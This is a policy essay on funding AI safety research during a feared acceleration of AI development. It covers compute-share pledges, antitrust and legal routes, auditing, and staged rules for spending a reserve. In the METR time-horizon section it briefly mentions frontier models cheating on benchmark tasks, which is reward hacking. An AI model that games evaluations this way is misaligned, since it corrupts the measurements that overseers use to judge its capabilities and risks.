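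Cotra's reason is that a company that moves half its AI labour to safety while its rivals do not may fall behind within weeks, just when being behind matters most. She thinks companies are more likely to hold back for this reason than to try hard and find that their AI systems are too misaligned to help. OpenAI's history fits her prediction, since the Superalignment team struggled to get compute even before AI could do much of the research. Wiblin added that a company that had not planned ahead might still be debating the change when it was too late.

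Her remedy is to raise the share steadily as AI improves. Large companies find abrupt changes difficult, so the last step should be small. Suppose a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter, and it wants to raise the safety share from 6% to 50%. If it does this in one quarter, compute for all other work falls by a third. If it spreads the change evenly over ten quarters, compute for other work still grows by 16–20% every quarter. Even four quarters would avoid any cuts, though growth in that compute would fall to 3% by the last quarter.

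A gradual increase drawn from new compute would be much easier to agree on, because no team would have to give up chips it already had. But the company would still fall behind a rival that used all its new compute for capability research. The increase also needs to start before the acceleration begins, because compute may not grow fast enough during a few months of acceleration to supply it.

### Who gives up the compute

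The extra compute has to come from customers or from capability research (work that makes AI more capable). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two in an economic model where a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each new capability arrives.

Taking compute for safety work from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from the compute that serves customers doesn't cause this delay. If finishing the development of frontier AI would improve customers' services enormously, customers would lose a lot from the delay, so the compute should come from their share. If the improvement would be smaller, some should come from capability research too.

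Under the main settings of Gan's model, moving a large amount of resources from serving customers to safety work early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These starting risks are assumptions, and the benefit depends on how productive safety work is. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. This suggests that a company could do a lot of safety work without delaying its next model, which would make the work easier to defend against competitive pressure. The company would still lose revenue, which it may not be able to afford if it owes its suppliers tens of billions of dollars.

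Among the fixed shares tested in Gan's model, choosing one before knowing how well safety research will work is only slightly worse than choosing with that knowledge, unless the research also makes AI more capable.

### What counts as safety research

Much safety research also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both less dangerous and more attractive to customers. A company could therefore claim to devote a large share of its compute and AI labour to safety by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

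A company could meet most of a 20% safety commitment by counting monitoring. If every 100 units of ordinary work need 20 units of monitoring, monitoring is already 17% of the total, and the company needs only 5 more units of anything it calls safety to reach 20%. Monitoring is valuable, and a company should not have a reason to cut it, but a commitment should count monitoring, product safety and research on future systems separately.

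Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, define and limit capability research instead of reserving compute for safety. In their example, a company that normally spends 66% of its compute on capability research cuts this to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. An auditor then doesn't have to judge whether each safety project is any good. But the limit doesn't guarantee safety research, because the company could spend almost none of the remaining 29% on it.

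A stricter rule would count research only if the company shows it to outsiders who can judge it. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wants a minimum share for transparent safety research. Some results would reveal weaknesses that attackers could use, so the company would have to show those results to an auditor in private.

### A public pledge

A company can make a pledge immediately and without anyone else's permission. It chooses what to count, and outsiders can't check the result unless it publishes its records or gives them access. OpenAI's promise shows that a company can weaken a pledge without withdrawing it by broadening its purpose, calculating the pledged share from an old compute total, or delivering most of the compute only at the end.

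A better pledge would state what percentage of the company's current compute is reserved for safety work each quarter and name the people who can decide how to use it. Executives would have to publish a reason for refusing any request within that budget. The pledge should also give safety researchers access to the company's best internal model, because a fifth of its chips would be much less useful to researchers who had to use an older model.

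*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, asks companies to commit to using 25% of their compute for safety once AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and to increase the share after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 169 points. The post bases the 25% figure on nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of capital costs.

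Companies might find it easier to agree to this than to an immediate increase, because they wouldn't have to act on it until later. But the threshold may come too late. ptd cites an estimate that AI will surpass top human experts at 210 points, and notes that five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete. On that scale, the safety share would reach 25% only one doubling before AI surpassed the experts. ptd concedes that the demand is far too weak by the standards of other proposals, but hopes it would set a precedent. A company could also postpone its obligation by not releasing or testing its best model, unless the pledge covers internal models.

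### A contract between companies

Companies that fear falling behind could make the same commitment together. In the interview, Wiblin suggested a contract in which each would spend 50% of its compute on safety, so that none lost its relative position. Cotra replied that this would probably run into "big antitrust issues".

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. A contract that limits how much compute each company may use for customers and new models could have this effect, even if the companies sign it for good reasons. The companies might argue that the contract covers only safety, but a court could still ask whether they needed a joint limit to achieve that safety. Exchanging detailed plans for future compute could cause further legal trouble. If each company independently chose to set aside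 50% for safety work, there would be no agreement to challenge, but none could rely on the others to do the same.

Wiblin suggested exempting the companies from antitrust law or having the government coordinate them. The Defense Production Act is one possible route, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved under the Act. Officials would first have to accept that the agreement served national defence. Getting approval during crunch time could take up much of the time available, so the companies should draft the agreement and seek approval beforehand.

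The contract would need a common definition of safety research and an auditor whom all the companies trust. The auditor could inspect each company's records and tell the others only whether it had complied, which would protect trade secrets and mean the companies shared fewer sensitive plans. Companies would have a strong incentive to report rivals they suspected of cheating, but they could also gain a lot by cheating themselves. If two companies each have 100 units of compute and promise 50 for safety, one that disguises 20 units of capability research as safety work has 70 units for capability research, while its rival has 50. A company outside the contract with the same amount of compute could use all 100 units for capability research.

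### A legal minimum

A law could bind every company in a country without needing them to agree, which would avoid most of the antitrust problem. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, limits on the model that companies may use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. Such a law could apply the shares to current compute and require companies to meet them every month.

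Cotra doubts that regulators could enforce a 50% rule. Auditors might have to ask each team leader what they were working on, and would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a misleading answer. She said governments did not have people with that knowledge. A company could also technically comply by running thousands of nearly identical safety tests, or by doing its capability research through a subsidiary abroad.

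Even measuring how much compute safety teams get is difficult. Suppose a company gives its safety teams 200 hours on old chips and its other teams 800 hours on new ones that are four times as fast. Safety gets 20% of the chip-hours but only about 6% of the computing, equivalent to 200 out of 3,400 hours on the old chips. Dean and Larsen would therefore weight chip-hours by the type of chip. Some differences between chips depend on the task, so companies would probably argue about the weights.

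A minimum share also doesn't ensure that the work is good. A reluctant company could assign its least capable staff and AI models to it. A legal minimum would therefore probably work best for companies that already wanted to do more safety research but were afraid of losing ground to rivals.

### Regular reporting

Reporting would show whether a company was following a schedule like Cotra's, though it would not oblige the company to do any safety work. She wants to know how companies divide human labour, internal AI inference and fine-tuning effort (training models further for particular work) between safety and capabilities. If a company reported only its human labour, it could say that a fifth of its staff worked on safety even if those staff had almost no AI labour to direct. She worries that reporting could give companies an incentive to relabel work to make their numbers look better.

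Outsiders would have to check the numbers from inside the company. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams'. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the division of compute. If the company chose which week to report, it could schedule large safety experiments for then, so the evaluators should choose the dates or use records for the whole year.

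Dean and Larsen propose a more complete system. Each company would keep a database of all the compute it used. Each entry would give the chip-hours and details such as the chip type, user, model, data and kind of work. The company would then weight the chips, sort the work into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. Auditors could check an entry labelled as safety research against the model and data the job actually used.

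Dean and Larsen think this basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have much more to gain by cheating. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, auditors could tell a 25% safety share from a 6% one but could not reliably tell 6% from nothing.

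## Deciding when to spend the reserve

A funder with a reserve can begin a drawdown (spending the money or claiming the chips and access rights) and then find that AI progress continues at its usual pace. It can also make the opposite mistake of waiting until it is certain, and begin when most of crunch time has passed. Wiblin fears the first mistake, wasting $10 billion on a false alarm, but a funder with that fear is more likely to make the second.

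### How sure the funder needs to be

Let F be the loss from a false alarm, D the loss from delay if the acceleration is real, and p the probability that a real acceleration has begun or will begin before the funder next decides. Spending now costs F with probability 1 − p, and waiting costs D with probability p. Spending now has the lower expected loss if

p > F ÷ (F + D)

If F is 1 and D is 9, the funder should spend once the probability exceeds 10%. At 20%, the average loss is 1.8 units from waiting and 0.8 from spending.

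A funder that acts at exactly 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten. Those errors are acceptable under the rule because delay is so much worse, but donors and journalists may see only a series of expensive mistakes. Acting at 10% is also dangerous if each alarm empties the reserve. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a real acceleration follows a false alarm, and that facing it without a reserve causes a loss of 9 units. F then rises from 1 to 5.5, and the threshold rises from 10% to 38%. A funder that can draw on its reserve only once should therefore wait for much stronger evidence.

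### Spending in stages

The funder can reduce the loss from a false alarm by spending a little at first, as in Hobbhahn's staged grants. The table divides a $1 billion reserve into three stages. The losses are invented and add up to the same totals as before, 1 and 9.

| Stage | Spending | Loss from a false alarm | Loss from delay | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | $50 million | 0.05 | 2 | 2.4% |
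| Expand | $200 million | 0.2 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Full drawdown | $750 million | 0.75 | 4 | 16% |

The first stage pays for trial runs, extra reviewers and model access. It is cheap, and the later stages depend on it, so the funder should start it even if the evidence of an acceleration is weak. If the acceleration doesn't happen, the reserve will still have $950 million.

Spending the reserve in stages helps when the funder begins with whatever takes longest or makes later spending more effective. The last stage then needs stronger evidence than a single drawdown would, because the first two have already prevented more than half of the loss from delay. Dividing the money does not by itself lower the threshold for the first stage. If the first $50 million prevented only a twentieth of the loss, its threshold would be 10%, the same as for the whole reserve.

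### What a trigger adds

A trigger is an observation, agreed on beforehand, that starts a drawdown or a decision about whether to make one. Even an unreliable trigger can justify the first stage. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 5% chance that an acceleration begins this quarter, and watches for a sign that appears in 80% of real accelerations and in 20% of quarters without one. If the sign appears, the probability rises to 17%. A second, equally reliable and independent sign would raise it to 46%. If both signs depend on the same company's internal tests, though, the second may add almost nothing.

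### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

For much of 2026, METR had too few difficult tasks to measure the best models. METR (2026) said in January that even its enlarged test suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 228 tasks, of which only five are 16 hours or longer. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. If a funder had agreed to act at 40 hours, whether it acted would have depended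 entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. This helps with the ceiling, but the update covers only public models. METR also warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure a new model late or skip it. A company that kept its best model private could enter an acceleration without any change in the published curve.

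METR's curve could also exaggerate progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete there 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the curve predicted. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, while real research is messier.

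### Anthropic's measures of acceleration

According to Anthropic's September measurements, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the same data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures would reach 100% in early 2028.

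A large share of AI-led work does not prove that research has become faster. In September, Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. That finding soon looked out of date. Mowshowitz says the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, about six weeks before METR published its own assessment. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR arrived at 1.9. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

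METR spent 11 weeks on this assessment, with access to internal test scores, compute data and about 15 members of staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

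Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has its own trigger for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI, not more compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already met it.

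These readings justify preparation, but an estimated twofold speed-up is not yet a rapid AI acceleration. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

### Why no single measure should decide

The estimate of 1.9 depends heavily on method. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Even on METR's main method, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Funders who wait for an estimate of 2 would not start spending the reserve at 1.9, although this interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Funders should therefore agree on how likely a figure above 2 must be before they act, and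 update their estimate of that likelihood with each new measurement.

Staff opinions are even less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In an earlier METR trial, software developers who could use AI took longer over their tasks than those who could not, though Cotra does not expect this result to last.

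A company also has reasons to distort its own numbers. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said that reporting very fast progress could attract imitators, while reporting slow progress could embarrass the company and discourage investors. An outside review reduces this problem, but the public version may leave out the most useful facts. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

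Delay can be as serious as missing evidence. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A funder relying on this review would have learned of the possible crossing almost four months late, nearly a third of a twelve-month crunch time.

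Cotra expects benchmarks to keep reaching their maximum before they can show that AI threatens the world. She considers faster discovery inside the companies a "very late but also very clear signal". An earlier sign would be the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, because people who hand over both tasks give up some control over the pace. Such facts may first leak as rumours in San Francisco. Cotra doubts that rumours could move governments to costly action, but a funder can reasonably spend $50 million on preparation after hearing a credible one.

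### Testing AI on the grantees' own work

These measures do not show whether AI can do the work a safety funder wants to buy. Cotra proposed that a funder and its grantees test this directly by repeatedly checking which parts of their work they could automate. She also suggested separately tracking grants that pay for AI, so that the funder can see whether their share is rising as fast as AI improves.

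METR's November update included a test of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is a large part of its own work, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On this evidence, a funder in November 2026 should not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI-designed evaluations, even if it was sure that an acceleration had begun.

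A funder could run a broader test every quarter. Suppose grantees supply 40 tasks they have just completed, each of which took a person 20 hours. An agent attempts all 40, and reviewers spend three hours on each result. If they accept 24, the work would have taken people 440 hours with AI (120 to check the results and 320 to redo the other 16 tasks) instead of 800, making it 1.8 times as fast. If reviewers accept only eight, the total is 760 hours and AI hardly helps. Forty tasks are enough to tell these cases apart but not to detect small changes, because a measured success rate of 60% could easily mean a true rate of 45% or 75%.

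The test would also help a funder whose own work is hard to automate. Cotra worried that AI might become excellent at mathematics or technical safety research while remaining poor at judging grants. Staff would then see little change in their own work and might not believe it was time to spend.

A high score is a reason to buy more AI labour even if AI research is not accelerating. If AI research is accelerating but the score stays low, the funder faces an emergency but can buy little useful AI labour, so it should spend on people and equipment, or on teaching AI the missing skills. The funder should spend the whole reserve on AI labour only if the score is high and there is evidence of an acceleration.

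### How fast a large funder can decide

Cotra described two to four layers of approval at Open Philanthropy. If each took two weeks, four layers would take eight weeks, or 15% of a twelve-month crunch time and 31% of a six-month one. A billion-dollar drawdown should therefore not have to start with a junior employee and move up through these layers.

Open Philanthropy moved much faster after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Foundation had promised grants to hundreds of people, who now feared that the money would not arrive or that they would have to return it. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding and moved staff from other work to help. Cotra, who had worked there for more than six years without making a grant, made around 50 in about six weeks.

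At that rate, one person could approve forty grants of $5 million in five weeks. But Cotra had to decide too quickly to look into any project deeply, and the round had no overall strategy. The applicants also had plans ready, because another funder had already promised to support many of them. The episode shows that a large funder can relax its normal process in an emergency, but it is weak evidence that anyone could spend a billion dollars well that quickly.

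Cotra later tried the opposite approach with a detailed call for better tests of AI agents. The call took from late 2023 to mid-2024 and led to $25 million in grants, plus $2–3 million through a companion call. During those months she decided much faster on renewals and applications from familiar people, relying mainly on their track records and goals. A reserve's funder should use both methods, investigating projects slowly before crunch time so that it can approve them quickly once crunch time begins.

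### The shortage of grantmakers

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (lukeprog, 2026) expected a new employee to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that when the organisation hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. At those rates, spending $1 billion in six months would take 20 to 67 grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on the post, estimated that the whole field has about 50 full-time AI safety grantmakers.

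Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety, or 28 for each grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio leaves out the people whom new grants could bring into the field.

The blogger Scott Alexander asked why the money had to wait when he could name five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. He noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. Muehlhauser answered that some good organisations want other funders, that some extra spending would not meet his organisation's standard, and that staff cannot re-examine every grantee every few months. He also expected most of his new employees' time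 to go into strategy and starting new organisations, which takes far more work than answering applications.

Spending the reserve would mostly mean expanding projects that funders already know, because there would be little time to found new ones. It should therefore take fewer hours of grantmaker time per dollar than Muehlhauser's work does, provided that somebody has recently checked how much each project can absorb. Temporary grantmakers could help, especially if they had practised beforehand. Julian Hazell, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, said in the same discussion that the field was already accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier.

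### Paying for results

Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, argues that grants are not "serious financial infrastructure" for spending billions. Alternatively, a funder can pay for results by specifying what it wants and judging finished work instead of plans. The best-known form is a prize. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft that could fly twice within two weeks, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. In an advance market commitment, the funder promises to buy a product that meets a standard. Five governments and the Gates Foundation used one to promise $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries.

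If the alarm is false and nobody produces the result, the funder of a prize keeps the money. F is therefore close to zero, so the funder can announce a prize on weak evidence, but it still has to hold enough cash to pay a winner.

But prizes have usually been slow. Eight years passed between the announcement of the Ansari prize and the winning flight in 2004. AI agents might need only weeks for some problems, but entrants would have to pay for compute before winning anything, so in a shortage only rich teams could enter. The funder could solve this by giving promising entrants model access or chip time from its reserve and paying the rest of the prize on delivery.

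Judging would also be difficult if agents submitted thousands of entries. Payment for results suits work that a machine or a small team can check, such as a patch for a software flaw or a formally verified proof. It works poorly for a new theory of alignment, because experts may disagree for months about whether anyone has earned the prize. As with staged grants, the funder should keep part of any test secret.

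### A procedure to agree on in advance

The following procedure is a proposal that combines these lessons with the three stages above. Its deadlines and voting rules are illustrative.

| Stage | Limit | Evidence that starts it | Who approves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | $50 million | Probability above 2.4%; one credible trigger may be enough | Either of two named officers | 2 days |
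| Expand | A further $200 million | Probability above 6.3%, and AI clearly saves time on the chosen work | Three members of a committee of five | 1 week |
| Full drawdown | A further $750 million | Probability above 16%, and the expanded projects pass hidden tests | The board or its deputies | 2 weeks |

Given these hypothetical losses, a funder that took METR's November findings seriously should already have begun the first stage. It could also have begun the second stage for work with good measurements, such as work on the failures that Chen and colleagues' agents learned to fix. The third stage would have had to wait, whatever the probability, because nobody had yet shown that such projects kept their value at $100 million.

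The funder should sign contracts with AI companies and chip suppliers before the signal to spend the reserve, leaving only the amount and the starting date open. Grantees should also sign their agreements in advance, including terms on publication, security and unspent money.

Each organisation on the list of pre-approved recipients needs a maximum grant, a plan for using it and enough reviewers to check the results. The funder should update the list every six months, because staff leave and a pipeline that worked with one model may fail with the next. Twenty recipients with maximum grants of $10 million each would cover the second stage.

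Every person who can approve spending needs at least two named deputies in different places, with working access to the bank accounts and contracts. If an officer doesn't answer within a day, authority should pass to the first deputy. A missed deadline could count as approval in the first stage, because the possible loss is small, but it should count as refusal for the full drawdown.

The funder should rehearse twice a year with an alarm and a small real payment, for example $100,000 of model use. It should measure how long it takes to get a grantee's agents running, and have one supplier refuse to deliver so that staff must switch to another. Rehearsals also let the deciders record their probabilities before seeing each other's, which makes it easier to notice who is always too early or too late.

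Each month, the deciders should check whether to stop by applying the threshold again to the money they have not yet spent. Suppose $450 million of the last stage remains, with a possible false-alarm loss of 0.45 and a delay loss of 2.4. The threshold is still 16%, so if the probability has fallen to 5%, they should stop, however much they have already spent. They should also pause any project whose results fail hidden tests or arrive faster than people can check them. Stopping saves money only if the contracts allow cancellation, so the funder should pay for cancellation rights when it signs them. If the deciders miss a monthly review, spending should continue at its current rate for two more weeks, so that a missed meeting does not shut down experiments during crunch time.

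## Who controls the reserve, and in whose interest

The people who approve a drawdown get their authority from whoever set up the reserve. In 2026, that person would most likely be a donor who has a fortune in Anthropic or OpenAI shares and wants to reduce the risks those companies create.

### Watchdogs and their donors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's current version, saying that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do these reviews. A non-profit that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from major shareholders.

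The two sides also have close personal and financial ties. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger said his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". KSL reports that in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally. This removes one motive for bias, but the money available for grants may still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, and outsiders can't examine the non-profit because the couple has not named it.

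The most likely result is a bias in which work gets funded. Transformer quotes a user of the Effective Altruism Forum who expects donors from the AI industry to be reluctant "to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer itself guesses that research on alignment and tests of AI models will do well, while groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, will get little. PauseAI's American director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient Giving of turning her organisation down to serve Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is hard to test, because a funder could also reject a campaign on its merits. Journalists who cover the subject can have a similar conflict of interest, as Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also supports Asterisk, which both publications disclose.

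A foundation with a larger stake in a company has more reason to delay publishing bad news about it. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $8 billion in one company's shares, and its researchers find a fault that would cut the share price by 10%. Publishing the finding would cost the foundation $800 million. If it held only $500 million of the shares, publishing would cost $50 million. Honest trustees might publish either way, but with the larger stake they would be tempted to ask for one more round of checks first.

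### Selling shares, appointing outsiders and disclosing interests

Selling the AI shares works best because it removes the incentive to protect their value. But most owners can't sell until their lock-up ends, and a reserve may want some AI shares as a hedge. Spreading the shares over many companies makes it easier to criticise any one company, but it doesn't help if the researchers conclude that governments should slow the whole industry, since all the shares would then fall together.

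Independent trustees can start work before anyone sells. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is such a body. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the trustees gradually gain the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic, they own none of its shares, get none of its profits and are paid only for their time. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. A safety reserve could adopt all of these rules except the consultation, because a company should have no say in who oversees it.

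Owners can also keep control despite the trust. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement, though the required majority rises as the trust gains power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's draft listing documents gave its seven founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, including the election of some directors.

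Fortune (2026) describes how Unilever bypassed the independent board of its ice-cream brand Ben & Jerry's. Unilever dismissed the brand's chief executive during a dispute over political issues and said it had "informed the Independent Board". It later spun off its entire ice-cream business, so that the board could no longer impose costs on it. To avoid this, the trustees of a reserve should own the money through a separate legal body, appoint its chief executive themselves and be able to spend without any donor's consent. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would not obviously meet this standard. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* describes the fund as a new entity within the company, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) expects the company's listing to put it under new pressure to deliver profits.

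Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, but also the weakest. It lets readers discount what a conflicted funder says, but it doesn't help a project that the funder quietly rejected. Policies on accepting money from AI companies and their staff vary widely. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety has published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees. A reserve should at least publish its holdings in each AI company every quarter, and bar anyone with a large stake in a company from votes that affect it.

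None of these measures deals with shared opinions. Many people at Anthropic, its likely reviewers and their funders hold similar views about AI, so a trustee with no shares in the company may still overlook the same things. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it controls a concentrated share of the money for AI safety, and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. In an interview with Stanford PACS, Tuna said Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. More donors will do little to correct those blind spots if they all follow the same advice. Two or three reserves with different trustees would help more, even if each were smaller.

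### Does a reserve speed up AI development?

A comment on Manifund's post quotes Mowshowitz's objection that someone who invests in AI to give more later may be accelerating the problem. The usual reply is that a small investor barely changes a company's cost of raising money. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not Anthropic. Anthropic benefits only if the purchase raises the share price, because it can then raise more money the next time it sells shares.

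This benefit is probably tiny. At the closing price of 23 November, $1 billion buys about 0.07% of Anthropic. The first offering raised $81.3 billion. If the purchase raised the share price by the same 0.07%, another offering as large would bring in about $55 million more. Anthropic's commitments for purchases and leases are roughly 16,000 times that amount.

The reply is much weaker for someone who, like Moskovitz, invests early, when a company has few other backers. It is also weaker for donors as a group. Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good. If the holders of those shares all kept them as a hedge instead of selling, the price would be noticeably higher. The conflict of interest and the race are therefore both reasons for the largest holders to sell. A small reserve with no other ties to the industry has little reason to worry about either. Compute futures,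 if regulators approve them, would send even less money to AI companies, because one trader's gain is another's loss.

Buying chips might instead slow development, the outcome *Just Compute* favored. The result depends on how chipmakers respond and on what the owner does with the chips before crunch time. The next table shows how many more or fewer chips everyone else can use if a non-profit buys 10,000 chips and rents out 8,000 of them.

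| Extra chips that makers produce in response | If the non-profit rents out none | If it rents out 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 fewer | 2,000 fewer |
| 5,000 | 5,000 fewer | 3,000 more |
| 8,000 | 2,000 fewer | 6,000 more |

A non-profit that recovers its costs by renting out chips can end up adding to the supply of chips. If it wants to slow AI development, it has to leave the chips idle or give them to safety researchers, and pay the full cost itself. A compute reserve's effect on the AI race is too small and uncertain to be a reason for or against having one.

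### What American law allows

The Internal Revenue Code treats a reserve differently depending on who holds it. It is strictest with private foundations, which typically get their money from one person, family or company.

Section 4942 of the US Internal Revenue Code requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets for each year, by the end of the following year. For a foundation with $10 billion, this is about $500 million a year. MacAskill's draft estimate of how much to give before the end of 2029 implied only about $150 million a year for a donor of that size, so a donor who wants to give that slowly can't keep the money in a private foundation. But the rule need not harm a safety reserve, because grants for preparation count towards the 5%. So do chips the foundation buys for safety researchers, but not chips it rents to businesses.

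A foundation may also count money that it sets aside for a specific project and will pay within five years, but it normally needs approval from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) first. A plan to buy AI labour whenever an acceleration begins is probably too vague. A signed contract for a particular project would have a better chance of approval.

These rules may soon matter to the OpenAI Foundation, the largest new funder. In the conversation published by Asterisk, Berger described the foundation as technically a public charity but suspected it would eventually become a private foundation. A 5% payout on a stake worth $200 billion would be $10 billion a year, ten times the minimum the foundation plans to spend in 2026.

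Section 4944 taxes investments that jeopardise a foundation's charitable purpose. The test is whether the foundation's managers invested with ordinary care and prudence, considering the whole portfolio. Treasury regulations under this section call for close scrutiny of commodity futures, options and purchases on margin, but don't ban them. These include most of the ways to hedge against rising compute prices. A foundation could argue that its contracts offset a cost it expects to pay, and it should get a written legal opinion before it buys them. The section doesn't apply to shares that a donor gives to the foundation, so it would not force a sale of donated Anthropic stock, though state laws on prudent investment might.

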